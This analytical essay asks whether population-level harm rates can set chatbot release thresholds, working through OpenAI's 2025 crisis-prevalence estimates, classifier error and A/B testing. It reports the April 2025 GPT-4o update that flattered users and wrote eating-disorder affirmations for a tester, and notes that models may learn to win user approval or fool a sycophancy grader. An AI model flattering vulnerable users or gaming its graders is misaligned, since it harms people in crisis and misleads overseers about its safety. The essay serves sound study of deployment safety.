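# How much harm should stop a chatbot release? Population-level harm rates as a deployment threshold

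## What a harm rate measures and what a release threshold would need

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by July 2025, that they sent it 18 billion messages a week, and that nearly 80% of conversations concerned practical guidance, looking things up or writing. A small share of users, though, write to a chatbot while they are planning suicide, developing psychosis or mania, or withdrawing from other people in favour of the chatbot. At ChatGPT's scale, one user in a thousand is 700,000 people. OpenAI also replaces the underlying model several times a year, which changes the answers these people get, sometimes for the worse.

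Developers have started to estimate how often such conversations occur and how often their models handle them badly. An obvious next step would be to set a *blocking threshold* in advance, a rate at which the developer has to stop, delay or roll back an update. Whether this can work depends first on what the estimates measure.

### Exposure, failure and attributable harm

Public debate runs three quantities together.

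*Exposure prevalence* is the share of users or messages that show signs of a condition, such as suicidal planning, in a given period, regardless of how the chatbot replies. For example, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This estimate does not measure how well ChatGPT responded to those users.

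A *failure rate* is the share of the model's responses that break the developer's policy for such situations. A grader, usually another language model, labels each response acceptable or not. The rate measures only the responses, not what users did after reading them.

*Attributable harm* is harm that would not have happened without the chatbot, or without the particular version of its model. These two comparisons can give different results. If someone dies after a conversation that every version would have handled equally badly, the death may be attributable to the chatbot but not to the latest update.

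The press confused all three when OpenAI published its estimates. One news report, *More than a million people every week show suicidal intent*, presented the exposure figure as a statement about how AI "can exacerbate mental health issues", which is a claim about attributable harm. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), as carried by the aggregator Briefly, said OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. The 9% appears to come from subtracting a 91% test score from 100%, and the test used challenging conversations that OpenAI picked because models tend to fail on them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gave the original figures, warned that error rates on such tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

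### Per user, per message, per turn

The unit matters as much as the quantity. Alongside the 0.15% of weekly users, OpenAI reported that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. torre.news' *Over a million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* applied the message share to 800 million users and got "about 400,000" people with suicidal intent. But a share of messages can't be multiplied by a number of users. Applied to the 18 billion messages that Chatterji and colleagues reported, 0.05% is 9 million messages a week. The average number of messages per user (about 26 a week) can't be used to convert one share into the other either, because the user share covers only explicit signs, while the message share also covers implicit ones.

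Weekly counts also cannot be added up to give the number of people affected in a year. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly sum is about 62 million, but it counts many people more than once.

Failure rates vary even more widely. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, reports two rates of unsafe answers about self-harm for GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025. The model failed on 5.1% of challenging prompts. In a sample of real use, it failed in 5.6 of every 100,000 assistant turns (chatbot replies), about 900 times less often. Both figures can be correct because most turns in real use are about recipes, essays and code.

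Readers probably want the failure rate among sensitive turns alone, but the two available figures likely can't be combined to give it. Dividing 5.6 per 100,000 by OpenAI's 50 sensitive messages per 100,000 (0.05%) gives about 11%, which is hard to believe because it would mean the model does worse in ordinary sensitive conversations than on a test built from known failures. Williams and colleagues looked only at the "Thinking" versions of the model and at a filtered slice of traffic, and their graders may define self-harm differently from the classifier behind OpenAI's figure. A threshold would need a numerator and denominator based on the same traffic and the same definitions.

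### From users to harms

The three quantities fit into one multiplication:

> expected attributable harms per week = users × exposure prevalence × chance of a bad response to an exposed user × added probability of serious harm given a bad response

"Added" means the probability of serious harm after the bad response minus the probability had the response been acceptable. Suppose that an exposed user has a 2% chance of a bad response in a given week, and that a bad response adds 0.1% to the probability of serious harm:

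| | 800 million weekly users | 1.2 billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed users (0.15%) | 1,200,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Exposed users who get a bad response (2%) | 24,000 | 36,000 |
| Attributable serious harms (0.1%) | 24 | 36 |

Only the top of this table rests on measurement. The 800 million is OpenAI's own count from October 2025, and the 0.15% is an estimate that OpenAI said might "change materially" as its methods mature. The 2% and the 0.1% are invented for this example. No published measurement rules out an added probability of 0.01%, which would mean 2.4 harms a week among 800 million users, or one of 1%, which would mean 240.

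In the right-hand column, the number of users grows while every rate stays fixed, and the harms rise by half. Use has since grown that much, to 1.2 billion weekly users according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides* reports a calculation by the broadcaster NPR, which applied the 2025 share to 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week. That is more people than in the first headlines, but the calculation includes no new measurement of how common suicidal planning is among users. To keep the example at 24 harms with 1.2 billion users, the developer would have to reduce the 2% to about 1.3%.

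The chance of a bad response is a chance per user per week, but graders score single turns. If each sensitive turn has an independent 0.25% chance of a bad answer, a person with eight such turns in a week has a 2% chance of getting at least one, and a person with a hundred has a 22% chance. Heavy users in crisis therefore face a much higher risk than the average.

The other complication is that the model may fail more often with more vulnerable users. Suppose a tenth of the same 1.2 million exposed users are in very long conversations, where the model gives 11% of them a bad answer and a bad answer adds 0.55 percentage points to the probability of harm. For everyone else, the figures are 1% and 0.05 points. The averages across exposed users are still 2% and 0.1 points, but the expected harms rise from 24 to 78 a week. Multiplying the averages gives the right total only if the added probability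 is averaged over the people who actually get bad answers, and those people are the hardest to study.

The formula also leaves out the harms that a chatbot's good answers prevent, which a full account would subtract. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of conversations from people who reported that chatbots had harmed them, cites clinical evidence that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients. But a model that helps some users can still harm others in the same week, and the study also notes that "even a small error rate can have tragic and irreversible consequences".

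### Counting cases from outside

The invented inputs are hard to replace with observed cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) assembles 185 first-hand and second-hand accounts, of which 102 describe delusions and four describe self-harm. They can show what kinds of harm occur, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many users the accounts came from. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides linked to extended ChatGPT conversations in 2025, with the caution that a reported association does not establish a cause. The worked example would predict about 1,250 serious harms a year. Seven known suicides neither confirm nor refute that figure, because most cases would never reach a newspaper and serious harm includes much besides death.

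The most systematic attempt is by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They point out that a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people report cases, how many people use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. For their self-harm case study, they tried to count the conversations in 2024 and in 2025 in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI system encouraged such thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them. The paper calls these cases harm, but in the terms above they are failures. The researchers first used two public databases of news reports, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, and then built an estimate from usage figures.

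| Method | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, cases counted by a language model | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 4 |
| Estimate from usage figures | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Estimates of harm for 2025 range from four to four million. Part of the gap arises because the methods cover different events. News reports cover deaths, injuries and lawsuits, while the usage estimate includes replies that only the user read. Two entries account for nearly all of the enormous jump in the AI Incident Database. One of them reports OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, which is a measure of exposure but was counted as harms.

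The four million figure has its own problems. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many Americans use any chatbot in a week (from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025) and applied OpenAI's 0.15% to all of them. This gave roughly 4 million sensitive conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They derived a failure rate from OpenAI's results on challenging conversations: 60% undesired responses until July 2025, 20% for the following two months and 8% from October. OpenAI said those scores do not represent ordinary traffic. At the 2% failure rate from the worked example, the 12 million conversations in 2025 would contain 240,000 failures.

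Mengesha and colleagues rely more on the trend than on the totals, arguing that a stable bias cancels out when two years are compared. By their figures, exposure tripled while failures rose by a factor of 1.7, so each conversation became safer. Their simulation gives this pattern, which they call "Mitigating", a probability of 58.6%, against 31.6% for no clear classification and 9.8% for a worsening pattern. But the bias cancels only if test scores and real failure rates move together, and the evidence for that is poor. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some disallowed output changed by at least half between one GPT-5 model and the next. Tests on challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, little better than chance. For self-harm, the test failure rate rose from 5.1% to 7.2% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in real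 use hardly changed.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident reports cannot fully capture harms this private, and that prevalence surveys and data from the providers are needed to cover what the reports miss. For a release decision, that data would in practice come from the developer's own logs.

### Where a threshold could act

A developer can apply a threshold at three moments, with different evidence at each.

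Before release, the new version has no users, so the evidence comes from tests or forecasts. Besides testing the model on challenging prompts, a developer can run a *deployment simulation*, which takes recent real conversations, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and grades the result. Blocking the release at this point doesn't take the new model away from anyone, because nobody depends on it yet. Williams and colleagues write that the release decision "can be informed by these estimates", but they don't give a value at which a release should be blocked.

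During a staged rollout, a small share of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. If the developer picks them at random, this is an *A/B test*, and a difference between the groups is good evidence that the new version caused it. In the worked example, a test on one percent of 800 million users would include 8 million people, of whom 12,000 would be exposed, 240 would get a bad answer and an average of 0.24 would suffer serious harm in a week. A version that doubled the harm would produce about one case every two weeks instead of one every four, and the developer would still have to hear of the case and establish its cause. A grader could detect a rise from 240 failures to 480. A usable threshold therefore has to be based on the failure rate and an assumption about how failures lead to harm.

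After launch, the developer can grade a sample of real conversations to obtain a *production rate*. The evidence is best at this stage, but users have already encountered the failures, and withdrawing a model can hurt people who have come to depend on it. Chance also still has a large effect on the measured rate. For GPT-5.4, launched in March 2026, Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release and graded one turn in each. At a true rate of 5 failures per 100,000, a sample of that size would contain about 35 failures, but chance alone can produce a count anywhere from 24 to 47. With 200,000 conversations, the size of their samples for earlier models, the expected count is 10 and the range is 4 to 17. A limit of 5 per 100,000 therefore needs a specified sample size and a rule for whether the best estimate or the upper end of the range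 must stay below it.

The limit can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold sets a fixed value, such as 5 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns. GPT-5, at 5.6, would have exceeded it, and GPT-5.4, at 3.7, would have passed. But someone has to justify the number, and it depends on the grader, because a stricter grader raises the measured rate even if the model hasn't changed.

A relative threshold compares the new version with the one it replaces and allows it to be worse by no more than a set amount, which drug trials call a *non-inferiority margin*. If the same grader scores both versions, much of its error cancels. Nobody has to decide how many failures are acceptable in absolute terms, either. But a bad predecessor makes the threshold easier to meet, and small increases in failures can accumulate. With a margin of 10%, five successive updates could each pass and together raise the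 failure rate by 61%.

Neither kind of threshold accounts for user growth if it uses only rates. The fall from 5.6 to 3.7, about a third, would satisfy most rules of either type. But if the number of users grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion over the same period, with the same use per person, the weekly number of failures would be almost the same.

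## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when this could hurt them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short explanation of 29 April. OpenAI published a longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

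Some of the flattery was merely silly. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More worryingly, Bloomberg reported a test, retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. The test shows that the model could fail in this way, but not how often it did so with people who were actually ill.

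### What changed in training

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. To make an update, its staff test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them into one model. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

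The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

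If the problem comes from combining the changes, each one can test well on its own and the finished model can still be worse. A developer would therefore have to measure the failure rate again on the exact version it plans to release, and apply the threshold to that rate.

### The evidence before launch

OpenAI put each update through four kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
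|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and usefulness on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

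Only the safety evaluations could formally block a release. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used the results mainly to track progress. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work wasn't yet part of the release process.

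A test for sycophancy would have been feasible. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built one in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

Their account also describes how OpenAI chose the version. Engineers made many candidates and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language.

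The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review. A measured sycophancy rate might have prevented the release if OpenAI didn't know about the problem. But if its managers knew and gave more weight to the usage figures, they could have ignored a measured rate too, unless a rule required them to act on it.

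OpenAI acknowledges that it had to choose between the positive test results and the testers' subjective doubts. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

Florida's June 2026 complaint against OpenAI quotes the company's admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Eight more states sued in October 2026, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage trust and can reinforce dangerous beliefs. No court has established these allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

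### How an A/B test can favour a harmful version

An A/B test detects differences only in what the developer measures. OpenAI measured approval and use, both averaged over all participants, so a small group has almost no influence on either.

Suppose a million people get the new version and one in a thousand of them is vulnerable to its flattery. With the old version, half of all users come back on a given day. The new version raises this to 51% among the 999,000 who aren't vulnerable. All these figures are invented.

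| | Users who come back, per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 500,000 | 50.00% |
| New version, if all 1,000 vulnerable users stop using it | 509,490 | 50.95% |
| New version, if 90% of vulnerable users come back | 510,390 | 51.04% |

The new version wins even if it drives away every vulnerable user. It does slightly better if these users become so attached to it that they return more often, because someone who spends hours each day developing a delusion with the chatbot counts as a retained user.

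There is some evidence that people approve of potentially harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. The most common severe problem was a severe potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In separate data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these problems received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

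This suggests that a developer can't rely on affected users to report the problem with a thumbs-down. It doesn't prove that harm raises approval, because people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since they couldn't observe what users did afterwards. Replacing users with an automated judge may not solve the problem either. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer and is commonly used to supply rewards in training. It sometimes chose the more disempowering answer, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

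The April A/B test was also poor evidence that the update was safe because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it used as a measure of success had been a reward signal in training. A model that had learned to win approval would likely do well on such a test, whatever else it had learned.

OpenAI also said in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Repeated compliments may be pleasant at first but grating, or dangerous, after two weeks.

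A/B tests could still serve as a safeguard if the developer graded a sample of answers from both groups for sycophancy and compared the rates separately from user approval and usage. However, a small test would contain few of the rarest and most serious failures.

### How OpenAI decided to withdraw the update

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI spent the following two days monitoring early usage, internal signals and feedback, while users complained in public about the constant praise. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly while it prepared a full rollback. The rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT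 an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) confirms that all users were on an older version by late Tuesday.

In its account of these days, OpenAI mentions no measured rate and no limit that the update exceeded. The company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so it couldn't have counted the failures that mattered most. It reacted to complaints, which worked because almost everyone could see the flattery. If the update had failed only with people in a crisis, there would probably have been no such outcry over a single weekend.

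The rollback returned users to a version that was still too sycophantic. OpenAI restored GG, an update from late March, and said its behaviour was "more balanced". But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had improved GPT-4o's performance in maths, science and coding. With GG as the baseline, a relative threshold would have passed any new version that was just as sycophantic as GG.

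The harm caused by the April update itself is also hard to estimate. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are not limited to the few days when HH was available. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April 2025, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. Whatever part ChatGPT played in his death, those first conversations were with earlier versions. The cases may therefore be some evidence of harm attributable to ChatGPT, but they are very weak evidence of how much harm HH added.

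### Blocking a launch without a number

OpenAI's main reform was to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch, just as it already did with other safety risks. It committed to blocking launches "based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

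OpenAI didn't set a blocking threshold as defined here. It didn't specify what rate of sycophancy would stop an update, how much worse than the previous version an update could be, or how many testers would have to object.

There are good reasons for a qualitative rule. In the April review, only the testers' impressions pointed to the problem, and nobody could have set a limit for a behaviour that OpenAI wasn't measuring. The update would have passed a numerical rule based on the existing tests. However, a qualitative rule leaves the decision to the same managers. The rule allows them to act on the testers' doubts, but outsiders can't check whether they should have done so in a particular case. OpenAI also doesn't report in its post how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine, so readers can't judge how many good updates such a rule might delay.

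OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before launch. This might have helped in April. The randomly chosen users in the A/B test liked HH on average, but ChatGPT's most vocal users disliked it immediately, and volunteers are probably more like the vocal users. Volunteers may be less useful for finding harm to people in crisis, who have little reason to sign up as testers.

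Commercial pressure on these judgments continued. In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) stated that the company cared more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defended looking at return visits as a sign that people find the product useful. That may be true for most users, but the company still has to weigh a tester's objection to a popular model against a numerical growth target.

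### Measuring sycophancy in GPT-5

By August 2025, OpenAI had the measurement of sycophancy that it lacked in April. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety documentation for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default, reports results for gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they might elicit a bad answer, gpt-5-main had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on real traffic, OpenAI graded a random sample of answers and found sycophancy 69% less prevalent than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less prevalent for paid users.

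The A/B result is more useful for a release decision because it compares two versions in ordinary use. A developer could set a non-inferiority margin for this rate, and a similar comparison of HH with GG might well have exposed the problem before the full rollout. But OpenAI called the measurement preliminary and gave no sample size or margin of error.

It also gave no absolute rates. If 10% of GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic, a 69% fall would leave 3.1%. If 1% were, it would leave 0.31%. At ChatGPT's 18 billion messages a week, with one answer to each, those remaining rates would mean about 560 million and 56 million sycophantic answers a week. The score of 0.145 can't be read as a share of ordinary answers, because it comes from selected messages and reflects how sycophantic the answers were.

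OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. The system card doesn't specify whether the same grader produced the published results. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the model learning what that grader accepts, much as the April update learned what users would approve of.

A real fall in sycophancy may not bring an equal fall in serious failures. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 reduced "non-ideal" answers in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. That figure is only a lower limit, and it uses a different measure from the 70% reduction in flattery, but the two give no reason to assume that the model is also 70% safer for someone in a crisis.

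The same system card shows how OpenAI handled measured regressions in other areas three months after its reforms. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories: threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI noted that o4-mini, an existing model, scored about as badly on threatening hate speech, and that its researchers had judged the sexual exploitation violations low in severity. OpenAI released the model and promised improvements in both categories.

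## OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of users in crisis

When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update in April 2025, it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. On 27 October, it published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show such signs in a given week. The counts of people below assume 800 million weekly users.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
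|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI uses the term *emotional reliance* for a user's attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

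Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because users can show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the overlap, so the number of people with at least one sign could be from 1.2 million to about 3 million. OpenAI described all three estimates as initial and said they might change.

The first row uses the same definition for users and messages, so the two shares can be compared. Users send about 26 messages a week on average, so the shares imply about four messages a week with signs of psychosis or mania for each user who shows them. If a few of these users send dozens, most of the others send only one or two, which is very little text for judging someone's mental state.

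### From conversations to a percentage

OpenAI starts with what it calls a *taxonomy*, a detailed guide that describes sensitive conversations and good and bad answers to them. Outside experts review the definitions. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signs such as isolated delusions. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and because its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. None of the three rows covers eating disorders, which a journalist used to test the April update.

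An automated classifier then looks for these signs in real conversations, and the estimate starts from the share of users it flags. OpenAI didn't publish the number of conversations it examined, a margin of error or the classifier's accuracy.

OpenAI published one measure of how often experts agree. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, and some of them rated over 1,800 of the models' answers as desirable or undesirable. Different experts reached the same conclusion in 71–77% of cases. This figure doesn't show whether clinicians would agree on which users were in crisis, because they were rating the models' answers.

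Some of the clinicians' agreement would also occur by chance. If two clinicians each called half of the answers undesirable at random, they would agree 50% of the time, so 74% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each called only a fifth undesirable at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be a much weaker result. An automated grader has to follow one standard, although the experts have several. A model that fails 8% of a test under one defensible standard might fail considerably more or less under another.

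Clinicians can agree much more on who is in crisis when the cases are clear. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports almost perfect agreement between two clinicians who labeled 1,800 simulated messages. But 91% of the crisis messages expressed the risk directly, and the non-crisis messages were about matters such as appointments and insurance. Real users may joke about death, write fiction or ask on behalf of a friend.

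### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier makes two kinds of mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate therefore mixes real cases with false alarms:

> observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

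> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that OpenAI's classifier flagged 0.15% of users for suicidal planning and had a sensitivity of 80%:

| Specificity | True rate | People, of 800 million | Share of flagged users who are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.188% | 1.5 million | 100% |
| 99.95% | 0.125% | 1 million | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.063% | 500,000 | 33% |
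| 99.85% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

With a specificity of 99.85%, which would be excellent for most purposes, every flagged user could be a false alarm, because a false-alarm rate of 0.15% among healthy users is enough to produce the whole estimate. The estimate for psychosis and mania is even more sensitive to false alarms because these conditions are rarer. With a specificity of 99.95%, it would fall from 0.07% to 0.025%, or 200,000 people.

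The published estimate could also be well below the true rate of suicidal planning. If the classifier has a specificity of 99.95% but finds only 40% of real cases, the true rate is 0.25%.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote, explaining that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It didn't say whether 0.15% is the raw share of flagged users or a corrected figure. The table therefore shows how much the answer could depend on the classifier, but not that OpenAI's estimate is wrong.

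A developer could find out by having clinicians check a sample. Measuring specificity directly would take a large sample, since even among 20,000 users without suicidal plans, a specificity of 99.95% would produce only about 10 false alarms and one of 99.85% about 30. It would take less work to review 1,000 flagged users and count the real cases. Missed cases are harder to find. In the second row of the table, they make up 0.025% of users, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 4,000 unflagged people to find one.

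Nelson and colleagues show how quickly the share of false alarms among flagged messages rises as a condition becomes rarer. They compared a filter built by their employer, the health technology company Verily, with a public moderation tool from OpenAI and a filter from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are real cases. The lowest prevalence they used was 0.5%, so the last column extends their calculation to 0.15%.

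| Filter | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision at 2% prevalence | At 0.5% | At 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 72% | 38% | 16% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 41.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 68% | 39% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Even these figures are uncertain. The OpenAI tool raised one false alarm among 900 ordinary messages, and with so few errors, its precision at 0.5% prevalence could be between 30% and 95%. On a second set of 794 messages, the specificity of both the Verily filter and the OpenAI tool fell to 86–90%, and no filter's precision at 0.5% prevalence exceeded about 4%. Specificity measured on one set of messages may therefore not predict specificity on another.

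The study used single messages rather than long conversations, and most of its authors work for Verily and own shares in it. It also didn't test the classifier behind OpenAI's October estimates, which probably flags a smaller share of ordinary messages by mistake. The Verily filter would wrongly flag 0.8% of ordinary messages, 16 times the total share that OpenAI reported for suicidal thoughts and intent.

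False alarms also make improvements look smaller. With a specificity of 99.95%, a fall in the true rate from 0.125% to 0.063% would lower the observed rate only from 0.15% to 0.10%. To base a threshold on such a change, a developer would have to correct both observed rates and use the same classifier for both measurements.

### Three claims of improvement

OpenAI published the prevalence estimates with evidence that an update to GPT-5 on 3 October had improved ChatGPT's answers. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard pre-release tests.

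| | Bad answers in real use | Acceptable answers on the automated test | Undesired answers, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer | 27% → 92% | 39% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 77% → 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 50% → 97% | 42% fewer |
| Compared with | GPT-5 of 15 August | The previous GPT-5 | GPT-4o |

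The test scores look more dramatic than the other results partly because they count acceptable answers rather than failures. When acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. Failures fell by 94% for emotional reliance and by 61% for suicide. The tests therefore suggest a larger improvement than OpenAI found in real use for the first two categories and a slightly smaller one for suicide.

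The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the figures from real use compare it with a seven-week-old version of GPT-5. The two results are inconsistent if they measure the same thing. If the August GPT-5's rate of bad answers in mental health conversations is set at 100, the October version's rate is 35. If 35 is also 39% below GPT-4o's rate, then GPT-4o's rate was 57, and the August model was much worse than the one it replaced. But OpenAI had claimed in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer bad answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, which would put GPT-4o's rate above 133.

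This is probably because the conversations and the graders differed. The clinicians may also have been stricter with the new model than the automated grader was. Under a release rule, a developer would therefore have to fix the baseline along with the limit. Otherwise it could choose whichever older model makes the new one look best.

The 65% reduction for suicide also reflects more than improvement in the model. OpenAI observed it while rolling out additional safeguards, and had begun to reroute some sensitive conversations to safer models. As with sycophancy, OpenAI didn't publish the absolute rates behind any of the reductions it observed in real use.

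### Why population rates don't settle the question

Many people think about suicide without ever using a chatbot. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports, citing the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers a year rather than a week. If each of these people had such thoughts in only one week, about 0.24% of the age group would have them in an average week. If they had them in four weeks, the weekly share would be about 1%.

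Both figures are above 0.15%, but this comparison can't show whether suicidal planning is more or less common among ChatGPT users than among similar people who don't use it. Most ChatGPT users aren't young Americans, far more people have suicidal thoughts than make plans, and many who make plans don't tell a chatbot, and nobody knows how large these differences are.

Comparing OpenAI's psychosis figure with rates in the general population is even harder. Population studies usually count people with a diagnosis over a year or a lifetime, while OpenAI counts possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week of messages. Suppose 0.5% of users have a psychotic illness (an invented figure). OpenAI's 0.07% would equal a seventh of them, which would be unsurprising if some wrote to ChatGPT during an episode. But the 0.07% could equally include thousands of people whose delusions began in conversations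 with ChatGPT.

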